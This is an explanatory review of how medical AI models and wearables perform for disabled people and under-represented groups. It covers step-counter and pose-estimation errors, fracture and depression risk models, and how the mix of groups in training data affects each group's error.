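Disabled people who do reach a clinic may be misdiagnosed because of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician attributes a new symptom to an existing disability. If a doctor attributes a wheelchair user's breathlessness to lack of fitness and misses heart failure, the record will not list heart failure. A model trained on such records learns to repeat the mistake. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because the test labels come from the same clinicians and the model is scored as correct whenever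 it agrees with them.

According to Emeto, manufacturers and researchers have validated medical and fitness wearables mainly on younger people who can walk, and have rarely checked how well they work for disabled users.

### Software that finds joints on video

Human pose estimation software locates a person's joints in a video, which would let a physiotherapist measure movement without attaching markers to the skin. The software learns mostly from videos of uninjured people. *The effect of depth data and upper limb impairment* (Boudreault-Morales, Marquez-Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it works as well for people whose arms have been affected by a stroke.

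They filmed arm movements by 12 people who had had a stroke, on average nearly four years earlier, and 12 uninjured people. They then compared the software's positions for the shoulders, elbows and wrists with those from a marker system. They tested two models, one that places joints in the flat image and one that places them in three dimensions, each in four versions. The average error of the three-dimensional versions ranged from 63 to 149 mm. No version was significantly less accurate for the stroke group, and every p-value was above 0.36. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.)

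This suggests that a model can work for people who were missing from its training data. But a comparison of two groups of 12 can reliably detect only large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. If the 16 mm spread reported for the best three-dimensional version describes variation between people, the study could easily have missed a gap of 15 mm. The stroke group was also 30 years older on average, so the effects of age and impairment could have cancelled each other out.

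The room had a much greater effect. The basic three-dimensional model had an average error of 13 mm on the public dataset it was trained on and 464 mm on another dataset with unfamiliar backgrounds. Before the stroke test, the researchers had adjusted every model using videos of uninjured people from the same study. Software that was equally accurate for both groups in that laboratory might therefore be inaccurate for both at home.

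People lying down or sitting in wheelchairs are probably harder for the software than people moving an impaired arm. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Perception, assessment, and coaching*, a review of video-based rehabilitation, that models trained on healthy people acting out patients' movements tend to fail when a wheelchair hides part of the body or the patient is in bed. This is plausible because a model trained only on upright bodies has no examples of a body seen from above and half under a blanket. But a hospital cannot use this explanation to predict how large the errors will be. The stroke study does not help with that, because it tracked only the upper body during arm movements.

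### Step counters and fitness trackers

Keppler and colleagues measured the errors of four commercial trackers. They divided 40 participants into four groups of ten by age (over or under 75) and whether they had a recent leg injury. Each person wore all four devices and walked at a slow, a preferred and a maximum speed, with a walking aid if they wanted one. The researchers counted the actual steps using video and a pressure-sensitive walkway. A negative error in the table means the device missed steps.

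| Device | Over 75, uninjured | Over 75, injured | Slow walking, all groups | Runs with no steps recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 4 (wrist) | −8.5% | −21.8% | −29.1% | 81 |
| Fitbit Charge 3 (wrist) | −14.3% | −29.0% | −100% | 129 |
| ActivPal 4 (thigh) | −20.0% | −20.0% | about −20% | 0 |
| StappOne (insole) | +4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The wrist devices depend on arm swing, which is small in people who walk slowly or hold a walker. The Fitbit's typical error of −100% at slow speed means that it recorded no steps in at least half of the walks. Speed affected these zero readings more than age or injury did, and they almost disappeared above one metre per second. The insoles, which measure pressure under the foot, were most accurate at slow speed, though Keppler and colleagues consider them impractical for daily use.

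The paper reports that zero readings made up 17% of all runs for the Apple Watch and 27% for the Fitbit. Those percentages are out of 480 runs, but about 27% of the measurements are missing, mostly because older or injured people could not safely walk at maximum speed. Zero readings were probably nearer 23% and 37% of the runs that took place.

When Keppler and colleagues left out zero readings, both wrist devices had a smaller average error than the thigh sensor. A researcher who assumes that a zero means the person was not wearing the watch would also leave these readings out, and would remove many of the slowest walkers from the dataset. The thigh sensor was about equally inaccurate for every group, missing about a fifth of steps in each.

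The injured participants took their tests within a week of surgery or diagnosis, so they are only a rough proxy for people with a lasting disability. The devices are also several years old.

Step counts are meaningless for wheelchair users, who need figures for pushes, distance and energy used instead. Mylonopoulou, Cerna and colleagues (2025) interviewed wheelchair users for *Experiences of Wheelchair Users With Spinal Cord Injury With Self-Tracking* and found that many distrusted the calorie figures on commercial trackers. After a spinal cord injury that paralyses the legs, the muscles shrink and the body burns much less energy, even at rest. A formula based on people who walk will probably overestimate the calories used, and someone who eats to match that estimate will gain weight, which strains the shoulders and may require a wider wheelchair.

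There are fewer measurements of error for wheelchair users. Mylonopoulou and colleagues cite a 2021 test that found an Apple Watch Series 1 accurate for fast pushes but not for slow ones. That model is long out of date, but the result resembles the one for slow walkers.

### Diagnostic and risk models

To check a diagnostic or risk model by disability, researchers need a dataset that records both the outcome and the disability. Few studies of mainstream models do this check, and Emeto describes fairness measures by disability as rarely reported. Recent audits have used other groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a model by diagnosis, sex and age; the model predicts deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto-area hospitals. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested an intensive care model by age, race, sex and type of unit.

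In *Race/ethnicity, disability, and antenatal depression in the United States*, Kim and Cabadin (2026) used a 2019 survey of 23,104 women to train separate models of depression in pregnancy for Black and White women with and without disabilities. In the study, 22.5% of the women reported depression in pregnancy. The AUROC was higher for disabled women than for non-disabled women, at 0.85 against 0.79 among Black women and 0.89 against 0.86 among White women, but the confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons.

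The models for disabled women looked worse on another measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for depression, 0 for none). Lower is better, and the score was 0.13 to 0.14 for disabled women and 0.08 for women without disabilities. Most of the difference probably comes from prevalence, although Kim and Cabadin take it as a sign that predictions for women without disabilities were closer to the truth. Depression affected 33.8% of disabled women and 13% of the others. A model that gave everyone in a group that group's prevalence *p* as their probability would have a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.22 for disabled women and 0.11 for the others. The real models improved on this baseline more for disabled women.

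The study's definition of disability is very broad. Kim and Cabadin counted women with "some difficulty" in any of six areas, which classified 45.5% of the sample as disabled. At the Washington Group's threshold, the figure would be at most 10.5%. The results therefore show little about women with severe impairments. The survey had asked about disability only in 2019, and Kim and Cabadin dropped 32,071 of the 67,710 women in the original data because some or all of their answers about disability were missing.

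Women over 50 with intellectual disability break a hip 2.3 times as often as other women, and men 3.8 times as often as other men. Neither of the two standard fracture calculators, FRAX and QFracture, takes intellectual disability into account. *Development and external validation of prediction models for major osteoporotic fracture* (Smith, Roast and colleagues, 2026) describes IDFracture, a calculator for this group that British researchers built from the records of 38,665 people with intellectual disability and tested on 76,385 others. For hip fractures, it ranked people correctly 84% of the time, on a measure similar to AUROC.

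IDFracture gave a higher risk than QFracture in all of Smith and colleagues' worked examples. IDFracture's predictions also matched the observed fractures well, apart from some error at high risk, so QFracture probably underestimates risk for people with intellectual disabilities. Comparing both tools on the same patients would provide stronger evidence.

The study was possible because family doctors in England keep a register of patients with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disability, but the records lacked many details about these patients. Only 3.3% of the people in the first dataset were recorded as having a mild disability, although most intellectual disability is mild. Ethnicity was missing for 41.9%, and Smith and colleagues treated all of those people as White.

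In *Cost-effectiveness of osteoporotic fracture risk assessment in people with intellectual disabilities* (2026), Png, Frighi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on IDFracture, estimated that using IDFracture for everyone with intellectual disability from the age of 40 would save about £7 a person compared with current practice. The average gain in health was equal to about one extra day in full health. Much of the change comes from assessing everyone, because they estimated that doctors currently assess only about 3% of people with intellectual disabilities aged 40 to 49.

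Few studies of AI for disabled people take practical steps towards equity or involve disabled people in the work. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications* (Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 health studies. About 60% mentioned equity, but only 12 studies took a concrete step towards it, such as recruiting a more varied sample, and six involved disabled people in designing or checking the system.

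The lack of results by disability is not evidence that models are as accurate for disabled people as for others. Software with an overall sensitivity of 95% could miss every ill patient in a disabled group that makes up 5% of all ill patients. Walston and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for sex.

### Finding disabled patients with machine learning

Software might be able to infer who is disabled when records do not state it. *Machine learning to improve analysis of electronic health data on disability* (2025) proposes two methods. One uses an algorithm to group patients with similar records, without defining the groups in advance. The other searches doctors' notes for information that was not entered in a structured field, such as a mention of a wheelchair or a sign language interpreter. The paper stresses that researchers would need to validate the results and follow ethical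 guidelines.

Models can already infer disability from structured data. In *Assessment of disability in the older adults using electronic health record–based data*, the best models sorted 523 older hospital patients into four levels of disability with an AUROC of 0.83.

Mathews and colleagues asked Medicare patients about difficulties with everyday activities such as bathing, dressing and walking, and trained a model to predict the answers of 57,544 of them from their insurance claims. Of the people the model flagged as limited, 80.4% were limited according to the survey. When the researchers applied the model to all 31.5 million people in traditional Medicare, it flagged 3.9 million. The official disability item had missed 63% of those 3.9 million.

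The model also misses many people, as 12.9% of those it did not flag had limitations. If both rates hold for everyone in traditional Medicare, about 10% of all beneficiaries have limitations and are flagged, and another 11% have limitations and are missed, so the model's sensitivity is a little under one half. The people it misses may include some of the most impaired, because people who struggle to reach a doctor generate few claims. Researchers who use such a method to find disabled patients for testing a diagnostic model will get those with the fullest records, and the diagnostic model is likely to do better on them than on disabled people in general.

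A deeper objection is that sorting people by diagnosis misdescribes disability. Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025), in *Automating Misrecognition*, held discussion groups about automated decisions in Australia, including four groups of six disabled people. All four worried that such systems would fail to recognise them properly, while the groups of people without disabilities hardly mentioned it. Participants argued that two people with the same diagnosis can live very differently, depending on their surroundings, money and support, and said that officials and automated forms disregarded what they knew about their own needs. One woman said of an automated questionnaire that "none of these questions fitted".

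Some of the disabled participants nevertheless preferred a machine, because human assessors had treated them with prejudice. The participants were discussing decisions about individuals, such as who qualifies for support or a job, where a wrong category can cost someone their income. The objection has less force when researchers use a category only to compare a model's accuracy between groups, since no individual gains or loses by it. Even then, a diagnosis is often the wrong category. To test a step counter, researchers need to know how fast people walk and whether they use a walker, which they can't learn from a diagnosis.

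Inferring disability also takes the decision to disclose it away from the patient. Emeto warns that insurers, employers or immigration officials could misuse the data, and that people with rare conditions are easier to identify. Mathews and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by using their model to decide whom to ask. They suggest that Medicare send a short questionnaire to the people the model flags and to a small sample of the people it doesn't flag.

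## Why a small share of the data can raise a group's error

When a group makes up a small part of the training data, developers usually want to collect more data from that group. This can reduce errors that arise because the model learned from too few of the group's patients, but other errors would remain even if the developers had records of every patient in the country.

### Variance, bias and noise

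Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a group's average error into variance, bias and noise. These terms can be explained with an example in which developers train the same kind of model 100 times, each on a different random sample of patients, and apply all 100 models to one new patient. The most common answer is the main prediction. The best possible prediction is the answer that is right most often for patients with the same data.

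Noise is how often the best possible prediction is wrong. Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the main prediction. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients with the same record are ill. The best possible prediction is "ill", which is wrong 20% of the time. If 90 of the 100 models predict "ill" and 10 predict "healthy", they are wrong 26% of the time on average (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). Disagreement between the models adds six percentage points to the unavoidable 20% error.

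A group's error is the sum of the three parts, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part. (For yes-or-no predictions the formula gives weights to noise and variance, because a model that departs from a wrong main prediction is right by accident.)

More data reduces variance. A model trained on 50 ill patients from a group may learn a quirk of those 50, such as a scanner that several shared, and a different 50 would have other quirks. These average out as the sample grows. Variance is also higher for flexible models, which can fit more quirks, and for groups whose members differ more from one another.

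Bias usually means the model is too simple to fit both groups. Suppose the risk of a disease rises slowly with a blood marker up to some level and steeply above it, and most of group A is below that level and most of group B above it. If nine in ten patients come from A, a straight-line model will follow the gentle slope, because that gives the least error overall. Doubling the dataset with the same mix would produce almost the same line. Replacing some patients from A with patients from B would make the line fit B better and A worse. A model that can fit a curve could fit both groups.

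More data does not reduce noise, because noise comes from what the data leave out about each patient. A test might give a clear result for some people, with a 5% chance of error, and a borderline result for others, with a 40% chance. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B get borderline results, the best possible model is wrong for 8.5% of A and 15.5% of B. A better test for borderline patients would reduce B's error. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in their health or in how illness affects them, even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform unequally across them.

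Chen, Johansson and Sontag found examples of both kinds of gap. They trained models on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the models missed shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. When they predicted book ratings from reviews, the model did worse for female authors, and they estimated that enough extra reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

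One study used clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, even though they were 3.4% of the total and White patients were 70.8%. Black patients had a much higher error than Hispanic patients, although about 10% to 11% of each group died. Errors fell for every group as the training set grew, and some of the differences between groups narrowed. The number of patients therefore mattered, but differences in variance alone cannot explain which groups had the lowest and highest errors.

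### The scaling formula

To estimate how extra data would affect each group's error, Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve for each group. Each curve depends only on the number of people from that group, but a model can also learn about one group from another. In their preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

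A formula that Rolf and colleagues proposed in 2021 includes both effects. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, describe it as a power law, meaning that error falls as the sample size raised to some power. In simplified notation it is

error of a group ≈ a / m^p + b / n^q + c

Here *m* is the number of people from the group in the training data, and *n* is the number from all groups. The number *a* measures how much the group's error depends on *m*, and *b* measures how much it depends on *n*. The powers *p* and *q* set how quickly each term shrinks. The error floor, *c*, consists of noise and any bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

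Statistical errors often shrink in proportion to 1 over the square root of the sample size. In that case, *p* and *q* are both one half, and halving the error takes four times the data. Suppose a developer can afford data from 10,000 people, drawn from groups A and B. The table leaves out the floor, which is the same for either split.

| | 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 5,000 from each |
|---|---|---|
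| A, if only A's data help (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 0.0105 | 0.0141 |
| B, if only B's data help (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 0.0316 | 0.0141 |
| B, if A's data help a good deal (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8) | 0.0143 | 0.0108 |
| B, if A's data help as much as B's (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

If the model learns about each group only from that group's data, the 9,000 to 1,000 split gives B three times A's error. An equal split removes the gap, lowering B's error by 0.0175 and raising A's by 0.0036. If A's data is as useful for B as B's own, the split makes no difference. In the intermediate case, an equal split still lowers B's error, but only by 0.0035.

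On this curve, adding the same number of people reduces a small group's error more than a large group's. If only a group's own data help, another 1,000 people from B would cut B's error from 0.0316 to 0.0224, while another 1,000 from A would cut A's error from 0.0105 to 0.0100.

Including equal numbers from each group can still raise the average error across all patients. If A makes up 90% of the patients the model will serve, the average error is 0.0126 with the 9,000 to 1,000 split and 0.0141 with the equal split. The lowest average, 0.0123, comes from including about 1,900 people from B, nearly twice its share of the patients. A developer therefore needs to oversample B somewhat to get the lowest average error, and much more to get equal errors.

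The numbers in the formula are hard to estimate. When Alloula and colleagues fitted power laws to their own results, small changes in the data changed the fits substantially, so they used straight lines instead. The floor is especially uncertain because the other terms are usually much larger at the sample sizes researchers can obtain. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why results differ than for calculating how many patients to recruit.

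Developers can also test small changes to the data mix instead of fitting the whole curve. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) adapts one such method from earlier work on scaling laws. Developers add 10% more data to each group in turn, retrain the model each time and then adjust the mix according to how much each addition helped. In the paper, this took four extra training runs per adjustment. The paper's own method calculates the adjustment directly and did better on a synthetic image dataset. The mix it aims for may also have groups of unequal size.

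### Disease that looks different in two groups

How useful A's data is for B depends on whether the same signs mean the same thing in both groups. They may not, even when the disease is the same. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of two places with different rules for referring patients to ultrasound. Patients in one place are scanned at a later stage of disease, so a typical scan of an ill person looks different there. Researchers call this presentation shift.

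A pattern that holds in the majority can be reversed in a minority. The essay *How big data is unfair* describes a hypothetical social network that tries to detect fake accounts from people's names. Among white Americans, a unique name is a reason for suspicion, but in ethnic groups with more varied names, real people often have unique names.

How much a small share harms a group then depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose that a certain shadow on a scan means disease in 80% of the people who have it in group A and in 30% of those in group B, and that the shadow is equally common in both. A model that cannot tell the groups apart must give everyone with the shadow the same probability, which will be an average weighted by each group's share:

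| | A's patients | B's patients |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of disease | 80% | 30% |
| Model's estimate, 90% of data from A | 75% | 75% |
| Model's estimate, half of data from each | 55% | 55% |

When group A makes up 90% of the data, a single estimate for both groups is five points too low for A and 45 points too high for B. An equal mix reduces B's error to 25 points but raises A's to 25. Collecting ten times as many patients in the same proportions does not change these errors. Estimating both groups correctly requires information that distinguishes them.

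If the model can tell the groups apart, it can learn 80% for one and 30% for the other. But it must then learn B's figure from B's patients alone, so B's error depends on the size of B's sample. In the scaling formula, *a* is then large and *b* is small.

Models can identify a patient's group much better from some medical images than from others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports results for 11 combinations of dataset and group. From chest X-rays, models identified sex with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.95. From retinal photographs, they identified sex with an AUROC of only 0.64.

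Developers could also give the model each patient's recorded race or sex. Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity to US census data improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income. The extra field helps only when patients with otherwise identical data have different risks in different groups. *How big data is unfair* raises two practical objections to building a separate model for each group. Acting on a patient's race or sex may itself be objectionable, and people belong to several overlapping groups.

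### One threshold for groups with different scores

A group's share of the data also matters when its scores are higher or lower overall than another group's, because developers usually choose one threshold for all groups using pooled data. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, set each threshold so that the model caught 80% of the X-rays with a finding across all groups combined. A group that contributes few of those X-rays has little effect on the threshold.

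Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that, in both groups, ill people score two standard deviations higher than healthy people on average. Everyone in group B scores half a standard deviation lower than the equivalent person in A. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. The developers set a single threshold to catch 80% of all ill patients, with these results:

| How the threshold is set | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
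|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of ill patients from A | 82% | 66% | 14% | 5% |
| Half of ill patients from each | 87% | 73% | 19% | 8% |

The equal mix lowers the threshold for everyone, so the model misses fewer ill people in B but raises more false alarms in both groups. Sensitivity still differs by 14 percentage points between the groups. Lowering the threshold in the first row by half a standard deviation for B alone would give B exactly the same rates as A, but developers need enough patients from B to find that threshold.

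In Lotfinia and colleagues' models, the group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. A shift toward lower scores for that group would produce this pattern, whereas a model that was worse for one group could have a higher false positive rate and a lower sensitivity there. However, differences in AUROC between racial groups generally had to exceed about 0.08 at the Boston hospital, or 0.065 at Stanford, to be statistically significant, so smaller differences in how well the models ranked patients could exist alongside the shift.

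Scores can shift for several reasons, including a real difference in prevalence. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is nine times as common in ill people as in healthy people in both groups, but 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. By Bayes' rule, a person with the shadow has a 69% chance of being ill in A and a 50% chance in B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart gives both people the same score. Pfohl and colleagues show that such a model has equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups if they differ only in prevalence. A model that can tell the groups apart will correctly give the person in B a lower score, so a threshold of 60% will flag only the person in A.

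Critics of a single threshold and its defenders therefore disagree partly about what the shift means. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a single threshold treats people with the same risk the same way, and a lower threshold for B would send people for tests at a risk that would not qualify them in A. If the scores are lower because of something unrelated to risk, such as a different X-ray machine, a single threshold misses people in B whose risk is as high as that of people it flags in A. Checking whether a score of 60% means a 60% chance of disease in each group can help distinguish these cases, if the labels are right.

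### When more data from a group should help

Developers can look for signs of variance before they recruit anyone. They can retrain the model on random samples of their data and see how much its predictions for the group change, or train it on increasing amounts of data and see whether the group's error is still falling. Noise is much harder to estimate when each patient's record contains thousands of variables. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the test patients so that the groups have similar characteristics, to see whether the gap comes from a different mix of patients. But this check alone cannot distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by the model fitting the data badly.

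The theory predicts a large benefit from more of a group's data when its sample is small, its error is well above the floor and other groups' data are a poor substitute. The model must also be flexible enough to learn the group's pattern and able to recognise when it applies. The new patients should resemble those whom the model will serve, because data from one specialist hospital may do little to improve accuracy for people in the same racial group who attend ordinary clinics. Alloula and colleagues propose that the separation between groups in a trained model's internal representations predicts how much the mix of groups in the data will matter.

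If the same signs mean the same thing in every group, more data from one group should help it no more than data from anyone else. More data should also help little if the group's sample is already large or its errors come from noise. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest finding the kinds of patient with the largest gaps in error between groups and measuring something new about them. Among cancer patients in their intensive care data, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, but the smallest group had only about 570 patients in total, so chance may explain part of the range. If a group's scores are shifted, the threshold needs checking. Adding records with the same faulty labels would train the model to make the same mistakes. If the model is too simple, or cannot tell apart groups in which the disease looks different, increasing one group's share of the data will reduce that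 group's errors mainly by increasing another's.

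## Experiments that change the mix of the training data

The scaling formula describes how a group's error could depend on its share of the data. To find out how much share affects error for real patients, researchers train the same kind of model several times on different mixes of people and compare the results.

### How the experiments work

To test whether a chest X-ray model needs more women in its training data, researchers can build several training sets of the same size, say 10,000 images, ranging from no women to all women. They train one model on each set and test every model on the same men and women, none of whom are in the training data. The share of women matters if accuracy on women rises with it, but not if accuracy on women stays flat, even if it is well below accuracy on men at every mix.

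The prevalence of disease in the training data has to stay fixed, as well as the number of images. If 15% of the men in an archive are ill and 5% of the women, then 10,000 images of men include 1,500 ill people and 10,000 images of women include 500. Replacing men with women would remove examples of the disease, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Researchers usually avoid this by discarding patients at random until both sexes have the same numbers of ill and healthy people. A link between sex and illness can also mislead the model. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment that varied this link, using training data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or confined to men.

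The experiment tests every model on the same women, so a change in accuracy from one model to the next cannot be due to the women's age, severity of illness or label quality, unlike a gap between women and men in a single model, which may be. Any change comes from the training mix or from chance, and repeating the experiment with new random samples shows how much accuracy varies by chance.

The design has two limits. Women in an archive may be older than the men or have more X-rays taken in bed, so adding women adds those differences too. Because the size of the training set is fixed, every added woman replaces a man, whereas a developer who recruits more women would usually keep the men.

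### Balance between the sexes in chest X-rays

Later studies start from an experiment by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. The team used 112,120 X-rays released by NIH, with labels for 14 chest diseases, and trained models on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% female. Each set had 48,568 images, with the same number of images of each disease from men and women, and the team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

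Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained on women, and the reverse was true for men. Women's average AUROC across the diseases was significantly lower when women made up a quarter of the training data than when they made up half, but raising their share beyond half brought no significant gain. Models trained on a balanced set therefore did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The pattern held in the CheXpert images and with two other types of neural network.

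Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on the same two datasets but sampled the images differently. Some patients had dozens of X-rays, and one had 184, so a few people could dominate training. The labels were also unreliable, because the software that extracted them could label a report of "no change from previous" as healthy. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where they could. They trained models on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women and kept each sex's natural disease prevalence, so prevalence also differed slightly between the sets.

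Women's share of the data strongly affected accuracy for some diseases, but it did not explain most of the gaps between the sexes. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH images at every mix, even when trained only on women. In the CheXpert images, the pattern reversed.

This does not contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, because including more women in the data can improve a model's results for women without making them as good as the results for men.

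Anatomy could explain the remaining gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows can hide signs of lung disease from human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The cause is therefore probably in the NIH test images or their labels, and changing the training mix would not remove it.

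### Better results from the other sex's data

*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (Čevora, Glocker and Bai, 2024) found that software for outlining organs on CT scans sometimes worked better on women when trained only on men than when trained only on women. The researchers contacted the owners of 13 public datasets and obtained patients' details for three, but only two, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, were large enough to use. They trained models on one sex only, with equal numbers of scans, and tested them on both.

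They scored each outline by how much it overlapped with the correct one. The table gives the percentage change in that score when the training data came from the other sex instead of the patient's own.

| Organ and dataset | Women, after training on men | Men, after training on women |
|---|---|---|
| Right kidney, TotalSegmentator | +3.6% | −5.9% |
| Left kidney, TotalSegmentator | +2.5% | −6.2% |
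| Right kidney, AMOS | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| Left kidney, AMOS | +1.3% | −0.4% |

Models outlined men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator less accurately when the training data had no men, but leaving out women did not make the outlines of women's kidneys less accurate. The paper singles out the left kidney in AMOS, where women's results were significantly better after training on men. The overlap between the outline and the organ improved only slightly, but a measure of how far the outline is from the organ's true edge fell by about three quarters. A few badly misplaced outlines can have a large effect on that measure.

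Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more varied. Kidney volumes in TotalSegmentator had a standard deviation of 80 ml among men and 69 ml among women, so a model trained on men would have learned from a wider range of sizes. If this is right, developers should seek variety in the organs themselves, since patients' sex is only a rough guide to that variety.

Measuring variety has proved difficult. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated several measures of variety for PadChest, a set of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained separate pneumothorax models on images from all the patients, each sex and each of two scanners. The women's images were more varied than the men's on all three versions of one common measure. Yet models trained on men had a higher AUROC than models trained on women,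 both when tested on women (0.81 against 0.77) and when tested on men (0.82 against 0.76). Across the five training sets, the measures of image variety that need no comparison dataset were barely related to accuracy.

This is weak evidence that the share of women in the training data does not matter. The men's training set had 196 images of pneumothorax and the women's had 110, so prevalence was not held constant. The test set included only 27 images of women with the condition. By a standard formula, an AUROC near 0.8 would then have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, much more than the difference between the models.

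### Eleven mixes in images and text

Alloula and colleagues compared many ways of dividing data into groups, including by sex and race. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, skin photographs from HAM10000 and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. They then continued its training (fine-tuning) on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with nine runs for each mix.

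They fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the change in a group's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as its share goes from 0% to 100%. A slope of 0.05 means a gain of five percentage points. The paper gives the range as 0 to 0.14, and these are some of the slopes from fine-tuning the whole model:

| Data | How the researchers divided it | Slope |
|---|---|---|
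| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| | Age, under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| | Sex | 0.004 |
| | White or non-White | −0.003 |
| | At random | 0.000 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| | Part of the body | 0.082 |
| | Sex | 0.058 |
| | At random | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| | Mention of race | 0.037 |
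| | At random | 0.008 |

In the X-rays, sex and race mattered hardly more than a random division, while how the image was taken mattered much more. In the skin images, the slope for sex was 14 times as steep as in the X-rays. This may be partly because the fine-tuning set was smaller (3,184 images against 22,353). Malignant lesions were also more common in one sex than in the other (22% against 11%), and the researchers let the share of malignant lesions change with the mix of sexes.

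Alloula and colleagues also tested three common assumptions about which groups gain most from a larger share of the training data: those that were rare in the first round of training, those for which the model started out least accurate, and those with few ill or few healthy members. None predicted the gains consistently across the datasets.

The slopes probably understate the effect of leaving a group out, because even at a share of 0%, the model had already seen the group in its first round of training. When the researchers trained models from scratch on each mix, each group's loss on the test data (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers) changed about ten times as much with the mix as when they retrained only the last layer. The slopes were also about twice as steep on average for shares below 10% or above 90%, so a straight line misses some of the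 effect at the extremes.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues explain these differences with the latent separation hypothesis, which is about how a model represents each group internally ("latent" refers to these internal representations). An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses the list to classify the picture as "ill" or "healthy". If ill people from two groups get similar lists, and healthy people do too, what the last layer learns from one group works for the other. If the lists differ between groups, the model has to be trained on examples from both.

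They illustrate it with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Half the digits are red and half are green, and colour is unrelated to whether a digit is odd or even, so a model trained only on red digits also works on green ones. But a model trained only on digits below five does badly on the higher ones, because it has to recognise a digit to classify it as odd or even.

They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. The last layer in effect chooses a set of lists and classifies a person as ill if their list is in that set. ε is the largest difference, over all possible sets, between the two groups in the chance that an ill person's list is in the set. The largest difference for healthy people must also be at most ε. This largest difference is called the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two groups' lists follow the same pattern and 1 when they never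 overlap.

Ill people in one group are then at most ε more or less likely to be flagged than ill people in general, and healthy people at most ε more or less likely to be cleared. The group's balanced accuracy must therefore be within ε of everyone's, whichever set the last layer chooses. This is true of a model trained on one mix and of a model trained on another, so

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in everyone's accuracy

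If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01 between two mixes, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 0.07.

Under this bound, a small ε guarantees that the mix matters little, but the mix may also matter little when ε is large. The proof assumes that the lists stay fixed while only the last layer learns. Most of the calculated limits were between 0 and 0.25, far above the changes in the X-ray table. For the skin images, even random groups had limits above 0.5, probably because a test set of 1,000 images is too small to measure ε well. The calculated limits are not guarantees, because the researchers measured the distance for each number in the list separately and averaged the results. The true ε can be larger than this average, since two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine.

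The stronger support for the hypothesis comes from experiments. In all three real datasets, groups with more distinct lists were more sensitive to their share of the training data, both in fine-tuning and training from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the groups' lists together, the average X-ray slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have reduced the slope partly by making the model worse.

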